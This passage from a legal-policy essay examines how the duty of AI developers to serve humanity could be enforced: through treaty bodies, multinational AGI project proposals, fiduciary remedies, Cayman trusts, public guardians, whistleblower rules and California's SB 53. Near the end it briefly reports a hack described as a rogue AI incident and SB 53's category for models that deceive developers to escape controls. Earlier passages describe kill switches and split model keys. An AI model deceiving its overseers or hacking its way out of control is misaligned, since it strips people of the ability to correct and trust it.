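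The drafters planned a different arrangement for the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would own. The Authority's assembly would elect the Enterprise's 15-member governing board. Members would serve in a personal capacity and could not take instructions from governments, which would be barred from trying to influence them. This may be the nearest thing in any treaty to a board of directors for mankind. But the Enterprise would have to follow "sound commercial principles", and the treaty does not explain how the board should choose between earning money for mankind and preserving the seabed for it.

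The Enterprise would not have full immunity. People could sue it in a member state where it had an office, made a contract or did other business, although they could not make the member states pay its debts. An AGI project could copy that arrangement, which would leave someone like Jam better off than the IFC's immunity did. The arrangement is untested because the Enterprise has never mined anything. The Authority has not finished its mining rules, which its council delayed again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

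In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber considered who could claim compensation if a mining company damaged the seabed. The Authority's council had raised the question after Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, worried that sponsoring a mining company could bankrupt it. The judges found no provision explicitly allowing the Authority to claim, but thought its role "on behalf" of mankind arguably implied such a right. They also suggested that each member state might be able to claim, because the duty to protect the seabed environment is owed to all of them.

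The judges went no further than "one could argue" on this central question. They were giving an advisory opinion, with no damage and no claimant before them, so they did not have to decide it. They also pointed out that victims may get nothing if the sponsoring state has taken proper care and the mining company has no money, and they suggested a trust fund to cover such losses. The environmental groups Greenpeace and WWF asked to take part in the proceedings, but the judges refused and put the groups' statement on the court's website instead.

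The first lawsuits in the Seabed Disputes Chamber came from mining companies. In April 2025 the US government, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, ordered its agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then announced that it would mine through its American subsidiary. The International Seabed Authority began an inquiry into whether its contractors had broken their obligations, and two of the firm's other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, sued the Authority. The chamber issued temporary orders on 18 July 2026 and has not decided the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

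Under the convention, the companies had standing because they held contracts with the Authority. Member states can also sue it for exceeding or misusing its powers, but a member of the public cannot. The chamber may not substitute its own discretion for the Authority's, a limit that resembles the business judgment rule. According to EJIL: Talk!, the July orders suggest that the Authority must still treat contractors fairly when it uses that discretion. So far, the mining companies have used this court more than anyone defending mankind's interests has.

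The American decision is also a warning for an AGI treaty, because a country that never joins an organisation for mankind does not have to obey it, and the United States has the most advanced AI developers.

### Duties that any state may enforce

International law can also get around the problem of standing through obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), which are duties so important that a state owes them to every other state.

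The ICJ described the duties that states owe to the international community as a whole in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian investors who owned most of a bankrupt power company. The court dismissed the claim because the company was Canadian, so only Canada could have brought it. It added that every state has a legal interest in certain other duties, such as the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court added to this category the duty to protect the climate from significant harm.

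The Gambia, in West Africa, relied on the idea in 2019 when it sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that it had done nothing to The Gambia. In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the International Court of Justice held that any state party to the convention can sue another for breaking it, even if the victims are not its citizens and it has no special interest of its own. Bangladesh had taken in huge numbers of refugees, but that did not give it a better right to sue than The Gambia had.

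On 19 November 2026 The Gambia won its case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). It was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (AFP, 2026). The judges treated The Gambia's standing to ask for remedies as separate from whether Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention. They ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to compensate them, according to *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM). The amount will be settled in a later phase, and Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done to comply.

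The government in this case overcame a problem that defeated most of the plaintiffs in American courts. It had no injury of its own but sued on behalf of strangers, and the judges directed the compensation to them. States could write an AGI treaty that allows the same kind of suit. If the treaty obliged every member to prevent the release of models that could kill millions of people, Ghana could sue France for allowing such a release, even if no Ghanaian had died.

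Such a claim would be against a state, so the French director would not have to defend her vote. The ICJ could hear it only if the defendant state had consented to the court's jurisdiction, even though the duty is owed to everyone. States that join the Genocide Convention normally give this consent, but the United States and China opted out of the relevant clause when they joined. They would have at least as much reason to opt out of a similar clause in a treaty about AGI.

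The Gambia's case also took seven years, and the court had to establish what soldiers had done in particular villages. A judge could apply a specific rule, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, in much the same way, but a duty to use AGI "for the benefit of mankind" would leave the states with most of the discretion that company directors have now.

### Proposals for a multinational AGI developer

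Proposals for a jointly owned developer have focused on how to stop an AI race and attract powerful states. They contain little about what duties the people in charge would owe, or to whom.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single secure laboratory with the sole legal right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. The laboratory would start with systems no more capable than those that already existed, and stop if it could not prove a new one safe. Its scientists would go through background checks and a selection process that covered conflicts of interest, and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

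Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal has no board, voting rules, directors' duties or procedure for disputes, and it assigns no one to decide whether a system is safe enough to continue. They describe the project as serving humanity, though they would distribute its benefits among the countries that signed the treaty. They wanted every country to be able to join, but if Ghana stayed out, a fisherman there would have no share despite being part of humanity. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, has since called on governments to ban superintelligence.

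The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar took a more practical model from history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested money, received returns and voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5% under the first agreement. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to persuade some allies. If members could not agree after 60 days, an extra 8.5% was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches.

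Intelsat worked quite well. It covered every inhabited continent within five years, and members made most decisions unanimously. But for the first 15 years, a private American company called Comsat managed the network. Comsat also represented the United States on Intelsat's governing committee, so it supervised its own work. Its directors also had the interests of private shareholders to serve.

MacAskill and Hadshar left membership, voting shares and enforcement for others to work out, and did not discuss directors' duties. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, at least provided for arbitration of legal disputes. An AGI project that copied Intelsat's voting rules would do well to copy its arbitration provision too.

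Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes many specific figures and includes a plain-English draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1% of the investment, so if the project cost $1 trillion, a seat would require over $10 billion.

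The project's stated aim is to develop AI "for the benefit of all humanity". Countries that did not join but stopped training frontier models would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, Ghana would get roughly $47 million from each $100 billion of profit, or a little over $1 per person. That is a small amount, but Ghana's government would own part of the project, whereas OpenAI's Charter gives it no equity.

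The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later investors up to 23%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy equity but could not vote. The proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes but does not explain how non-voting equity would affect that share, which could determine whether the allies have any influence.

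| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Could the US make a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except 23% that companies have bought | 67.5% | Yes, just |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | Yes |

The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade five others. The draft treaty at the end omits that rule, so a government that signed it as written might give up its best protection.

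Neither version sets out what a governor owes. The draft treaty requires limits on the AI's training to keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but it has no such rule for the governors who would approve those limits. Because governors represent countries that expect a profit, they would probably behave more like the World Bank's executive directors than like the board planned for the Enterprise. Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself, and the draft names no court or arbitrator that another member could turn to.

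The project would rely partly on technology instead. Leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, which they could unlock only if two-thirds of them agreed. An ally that saw the United States taking over the project could stop it within minutes, whereas The Gambia waited seven years for a judgment. But a state wouldn't have to prove anything before using its switch. It could be trying to stop a dangerous model or to get a better deal on chips, and nobody would rule on its motive.

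The project would also hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the governments' model. An Anthropic director would still owe the same duties as before, even if she worked on it every day. The project could sue Anthropic for breaking the contract, but it could not hold Anthropic's directors to the duties its own directors owe. A contract that clearly specified which tests the company had to complete might protect the member states better than a fiduciary duty would.

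*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a safety board with the power to halt training or deployment, much like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The board could decide reversible matters by a simple majority but might need a supermajority for irreversible ones. It would judge only technical safety, not how governments use the AI strategically. That limit makes its job more manageable, but it means the board would not consider the risk that a member state uses a technically safe model to dominate everyone else.

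| Proposal | What the people in charge would owe | Voting | Disputes between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | A safety-focused mandate for the laboratory, but no duties for directors | None given | None given |
| MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025 | Not discussed | Weighted, with supermajorities; shares left open | Left open |
| Forethought, 2026 | A purpose of benefiting humanity, but no duties for governors | By equity, with two-thirds for major decisions | No court or arbitrator |
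| *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025 | The safety board judges technical safety | Simple majorities or supermajorities | Outside the board's job |

Other recent plans would supervise or restrict AI without building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give the United States and China each a veto over a technical body's decisions. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI supports a body led by the United States, with China as a member. Under either plan, the directors of private developers would keep the duties they have now.

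*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is unusual in suggesting that companies, researchers and the public, as well as governments, should have access to dispute procedures. It cites the World Trade Organization's system as a model, but only member governments can bring cases there. A Ghanaian exporter who objects to a foreign tariff has to persuade Ghana's government to bring the case, and the fisherman would have to do the same.

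## Ways to give humanity an enforcer

The fisherman in Ghana has almost no way to hold an AI developer's directors to a promise to serve humanity, whether the developer is a charity, a company or a treaty organisation. Founders or lawmakers could give someone else the right to enforce that promise on his behalf. A hypothetical breach helps to compare the options.

A developer plans to list its shares on 1 March. In January its safety committee reports that a new model gave testers real help with making a dangerous virus, and advises ten more weeks of work on safeguards. Waiting would push the listing to the autumn and cost the company about $3 billion. The directors read the report, and on 20 January they vote six to three to release the model on 10 February. The minutes record that "the listing date is fixed". No director gains anything that other stockholders do not.

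A charity and a treaty organisation have no shares to list, so suppose each owns the developer and approves the release. For the purpose trust, suppose the trustees elect most of the directors, knew of the plan and did nothing.

| Form | Who can sue | How strictly a court reviews | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Attorney general, a fellow director, sometimes a donor | Business judgment rule, unless the release clearly threatens the charity's purpose | A halt to the release, removal of directors, repayment to the charity |
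| Delaware PBC | Stockholders with 2%, or $2 million of stock once it lists | Safe harbor for informed, disinterested and not irrational decisions | A halt in theory; damages very rarely |
| PBC with a mission-only clause | The mission guardian, perhaps any stockholder | More strictly, if directors knowingly considered profit | A halt to the release; damages for disloyalty |
| Purpose trust | The enforcer whom the trust agreement names | Did the trustees use their powers for the purpose? | Compliance by the trustees or their removal, but probably not a halt to the release |
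| Treaty organisation | Member states, through the treaty's own procedure | Usually with wide discretion for the organisation | Whatever the treaty allows; immunity keeps most national courts out |

At an ordinary PBC, the line in the minutes about the listing date probably helps the directors, because stockholders' money is one of the interests they have to weigh, but under a mission-only clause it is close to an admission. The directors' best answer would then be that the mission needs the money from the listing, and the three who voted against could testify about whether anybody made that argument at the time.

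The PBC's listing would lower the ownership threshold for a lawsuit, but people who buy shares on 1 March could not bring a derivative suit over a release in February. That leaves employees and early investors, most of whom probably wanted the listing to go ahead.

### What a judge could order

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could keep the model off the market if somebody asked for one in the three weeks before the release. A judge would normally consider whether the plaintiff was likely to win, whether waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm, and whether an order would do more harm than good. Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear urgent requests within days, but hardly anyone outside the company would know about the committee's report by 10 February. After the release, a judge could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs only on its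 own servers, but if the company had published the weights, no order could recover all the copies.

Removing the six directors would not undo the release, though it might prevent the next one. A foundation with a special share, such as OpenAI's, can remove directors without going to court. A Delaware judge can remove a director for disloyalty only after an earlier judgment against her. The judge must also find that she did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm to the corporation, not to anyone else.

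A court can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over what she gained. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of Loft, a candy maker, had used its money and staff to build up Pepsi-Cola for himself, and Delaware's highest court let Loft take his Pepsi shares. This remedy would achieve little against the six directors, because the profit went to the company they serve, and there is no reason in fiduciary law to take it from the company.

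Damages have a similar flaw. Directors who breach their duties compensate the corporation for its loss. If the early release earns $3 billion and all the deaths happen abroad, the corporation may have lost nothing, in which case the directors owe nothing. Investors who bought shares on 1 March could sue under securities law for their losses if the prospectus left out the committee's warning and the price later fell. The fisherman's family could try to sue the company for negligence, but they would have to prove that this model had helped whoever made the virus.

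### Paying eight billion victims

Suppose a legislature changed this and a court ordered the six directors to compensate humanity. If each had $1 billion, they could pay everyone alive 75 cents, and sending each payment would cost more than that. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy nearly $14 trillion by the end of 2024. The directors' combined $6 billion would cover less than 0.05% of such a loss.

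American courts have faced a smaller version of this problem. In the litigation that led to *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), Google agreed to pay $8.5 million for sharing people's search terms with other websites. About 129 million people had a claim, so each would have received roughly four cents. The trial judge approved a plan that gave most of the money to universities and other nonprofits. The Supreme Court sent the case back because of doubts about standing, without deciding whether such plans are fair. Damages for humanity could go to vaccine research or to monitoring for new diseases. They should not go back to the developer, as they would in a derivative suit, or to a foundation that the same directors control.

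No payment can bring back the people the virus kills. The threat of a lawsuit may still make directors more careful, but they cannot lose more than they own, however many people they put at risk. An enforcer who can delay a release for ten weeks is therefore more useful to humanity than one who can sue for $10 billion afterwards.

### A certificate that treats neglect as disloyalty

Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a PBC can expose its directors to damages for failing to balance if its certificate defines that failure as disloyalty. This would probably not change the outcome of the invented breach. The directors read the committee's report and had no personal stake, so under the safe harbor they would be deemed to have met their duty to balance. The provision would be more useful against directors who never asked for a report.

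A founder could draft a more precise clause by listing specific acts, such as releasing a model over the safety committee's written objection, and making each one a breach of the certificate. A judge could then decide the case largely from the objection and the release date. But this raises the penalty without adding a plaintiff, so stockholders who wanted the listing would still have to bring the lawsuit. The certificate should also require more than a simple majority to repeal the clause.

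### Cayman STAR trusts

The Cayman Islands has gone further than most places in writing enforcers into law. Its special trusts, known as STAR trusts, can serve people, purposes or both. The *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020) allows the people to be "of any number" and doesn't require the purposes to be charitable. Vagueness alone does not make such a trust void. The trust document can appoint somebody to settle what an unclear purpose means, and if that fails, a court can draw up a plan. A private trust for all of humanity would fail in England under the rule in *Morice*, but it could be valid in the Cayman Islands as long as a judge could find its general intent.

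The fisherman would be a beneficiary of that trust but could not enforce it. Only an enforcer appointed by the trust document or a court can do that. She can inspect and copy the trust's documents and seek the same remedies against the trustees that the granddaughter could seek against her great-uncle. The law presumes that she has a fiduciary duty to act responsibly. If she neglects it, the trustee, another enforcer or anyone the trust document authorises can take her to court, as the law firm Ogier explains.

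Enforcers have begun to use these powers. In April 2024 the Cayman court confirmed that an enforcer may ask it to approve a momentous decision in advance, according to Chambers' *STAR Trusts*. Peedom (2025), in *STAR enforcer*, describes another enforcer who asked a court to make some beneficiaries pay costs because their conduct had been expensive for the trust. Neither case involved trustees accused of neglecting humanity, so it is hard to know how an enforcer would fare against such trustees.

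An enforcer also needs money. Cayman law lets her recover her expenses from the trust's assets, but a trust that owns only a share with no right to profits, like Anthropic's Class T share, may have nothing to pay her with. A developer that wanted a serious enforcer would have to endow the trust. At a 4% return, a $500 million endowment would provide $20 million a year, enough for a small staff of lawyers and AI researchers and an occasional large lawsuit.

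In the invented breach, she could demand to know why the trustees left the board in place, and could ask a judge to make them use their powers. But her rights are against the trustees, so she would need a separate agreement with the company to see the committee's report before 10 February or to stop the release. A developer could copy most of the Cayman rules into a Delaware purpose trust, which would be easier to defend in public than moving control of an AI company to an offshore financial centre.

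### Contracts with outsiders

A developer could make a similar agreement with a university laboratory, a government testing institute or an insurer. It might promise not to release a model for 60 days after its safety committee objects, unless the outside body consents. OpenAI has promised its foundation a contractual right to approve safety decisions, but the foundation, unlike a university, shares most of its directors with the company.

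Tallarita argued that AI developers can make a credible commitment to a social mission only if they give outsiders real powers and strong incentives to enforce it, but he thought the right incentive might be impossible to design. An insurer seems the most promising candidate because a premature release could cost it billions, though it would have an incentive to prevent only the harms its policy covers. A university that relies on the developer for grants might never object. The agreement that gives the enforcer its powers should run for a fixed term of many years, so that a new board cannot cancel it shortly before a stock market listing.

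### Citizens with a judge's permission

In England, two or more inhabitants of the area that a local charity serves can already take it to court under the Charities Act 2011, if the charity regulator or a High Court judge gives permission. If a legislature extended that rule to charities that serve the whole world, the fisherman and his neighbour could apply for permission to sue.

Cayman law offers another useful model. A judge may cancel a fiduciary's decision if the fiduciary ignored something relevant or relied on something irrelevant, and would otherwise have decided differently. The applicant need not prove a breach of duty. An enforcer can apply on behalf of a purpose trust, and the attorney general can apply on behalf of a charity. Anyone else can apply with the court's permission.

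A similar rule would suit the invented breach well if the company's certificate had a mission-only clause. Under that clause the listing date would be irrelevant, and the minutes suggest that the board would have waited if not for that date. But Cayman law treats a cancelled decision as if it had never happened, which can be done with a share transfer but not with a model that people have downloaded. Delaware's legislature would also have to change its PBC statute, which gives the public no claim.

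### A public guardian

Citizens can rarely sue in time because they do not know what a safety committee has advised. A statute could require developers to send a public guardian every written objection from a safety committee within 24 hours, and let her ask a judge to hold a release for up to 30 days. She would then hear about the virus in January. By comparison, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI ten weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

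The guardian would need her own technical staff and, unlike the Welsh commissioner, the power to go to court. She would also need protection from politicians. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse after one five-year term, partly because some members thought he interfered too much with their work. A guardian who blocked a popular model could expect similar treatment. If California appointed her, the statute should require her to consider people outside the state.

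### Whistleblowers

All these enforcers rely heavily on information from people inside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models, protects some of these people. It forbids a developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or her managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. If the employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

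One of the testers in the hypothetical breach could therefore call the attorney general on 21 January. But "covered employee" means somebody responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors from the definition, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Members of the safety committee are directors, so the law probably does not protect them either.

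In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the narrow definition. "Illusion" seems too strong, because the law does protect the people who know most about the virus tests, and other employees keep their ordinary right under California law to report violations. An engineer who overhears the board's plans would have less protection.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. In this case the reports might arrive too late to stop the release, but directors who had received them could hardly claim afterwards that nobody had warned them.

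### Objections to a stronger enforcer

A rival developer would have an incentive to sue if doing so could delay a competitor's listing for ten weeks. Legislators could bar competitors from suing and let them give their evidence to the guardian instead. Excluding them altogether would be a mistake, because they are among the few people who can read a safety report critically. Requiring a judge's permission to sue would also help, but only if the judge asked who was paying the lawyers.

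Most judges could not tell whether a model helps someone make a virus. They would not have to if the rule were about procedure, such as whether the committee had consented. A judge would have a much harder task if the committee approved a release and a citizen claimed that the approval was wrong. She could appoint an expert, but experts disagree about AI risks, so she should probably accept the committee's view unless the committee ignored evidence or had a conflict of interest.

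Delaying a release can also kill people. The medical model in the earlier example would save 2 million lives in its first year, so holding it back for ten weeks could lead to about 385,000 deaths. If the judge let 40 research hospitals use it in the meantime, that number would fall to about 96,000. A good law would therefore let judges restrict a release without banning it, and would make every hold expire unless somebody justified extending it.

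An enforcer may come to sympathise with the company she watches. Few people understand the technology well enough to do her job, and they tend to move between the same employers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to carry out SB 53. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that handles incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves do not make the advice wrong, but an enforcer who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to sue it.

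A single long term, followed by a ban of several years on taking a job with a developer, would help keep the enforcer independent. So would a second enforcer who could sue the first, as Cayman law allows. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies where separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers helped keep profit motives from taking over.

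Directors might respond to a stronger enforcer by protecting themselves, for example by commissioning reports that nobody reads or telling the safety committee to put nothing in writing. After *Smith v. Van Gorkom* frightened directors and their insurers in 1985, Delaware quickly allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness. The enforcer could avoid a similar reaction by seeking mainly court orders against the company, and damages only from directors who acted in bad faith. Lawmakers would also have to require a written opinion from the safety committee before every major release, so that directors could not escape the rule by never asking for advice.

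### Regulating the company directly

The duties in SB 53 don't depend on whom a developer's directors serve, so they apply equally to OpenAI and to developers that never promised to serve humanity. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

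If the developer's framework required the safety committee's approval, California's attorney general could prove the hypothetical breach with the framework, the committee's report and the release date. Neither the safe harbor nor the business judgment rule would apply. But the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about 0.03% of the $3 billion the company saved by releasing on time. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. The law also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, although the attorney general might seek a court order under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

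The developer also writes its own framework, and it has a reason to make the rules undemanding because it faces penalties for breaking them. Not For Private Gain found that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 is weaker than its existing safety policy. For example, the older policy covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new framework mostly covers models it releases.

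The Hugging Face hack exposed another gap in SB 53. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, and LawAI doubted in a commentary that the hack clearly qualified. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53.

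OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general and a state senator have since proposed a bill with "speed limits" for AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules that might not work. That is a fair reason to start with disclosure, but a weaker reason to leave out incidents as serious as the hack.

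In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that lawsuits work better than safety regulation when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and that regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Both conditions apply to AI developers. A law could address both by forbidding a developer to release a model over its own safety committee's written objection until a public guardian had reviewed it. The law would rely on the developer's own experts and apply before any harm occurred.

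In the invented breach, regulation of this kind would protect the fisherman better than a fiduciary duty would. Directors' duties would still be useful for decisions that no legislature foresaw, and they may be harder to override. SB 53 gives way to federal law, and to a developer's contract with a federal agency if it strictly conflicts with that contract. A mission-only clause in the company's certificate would probably still bind its directors.
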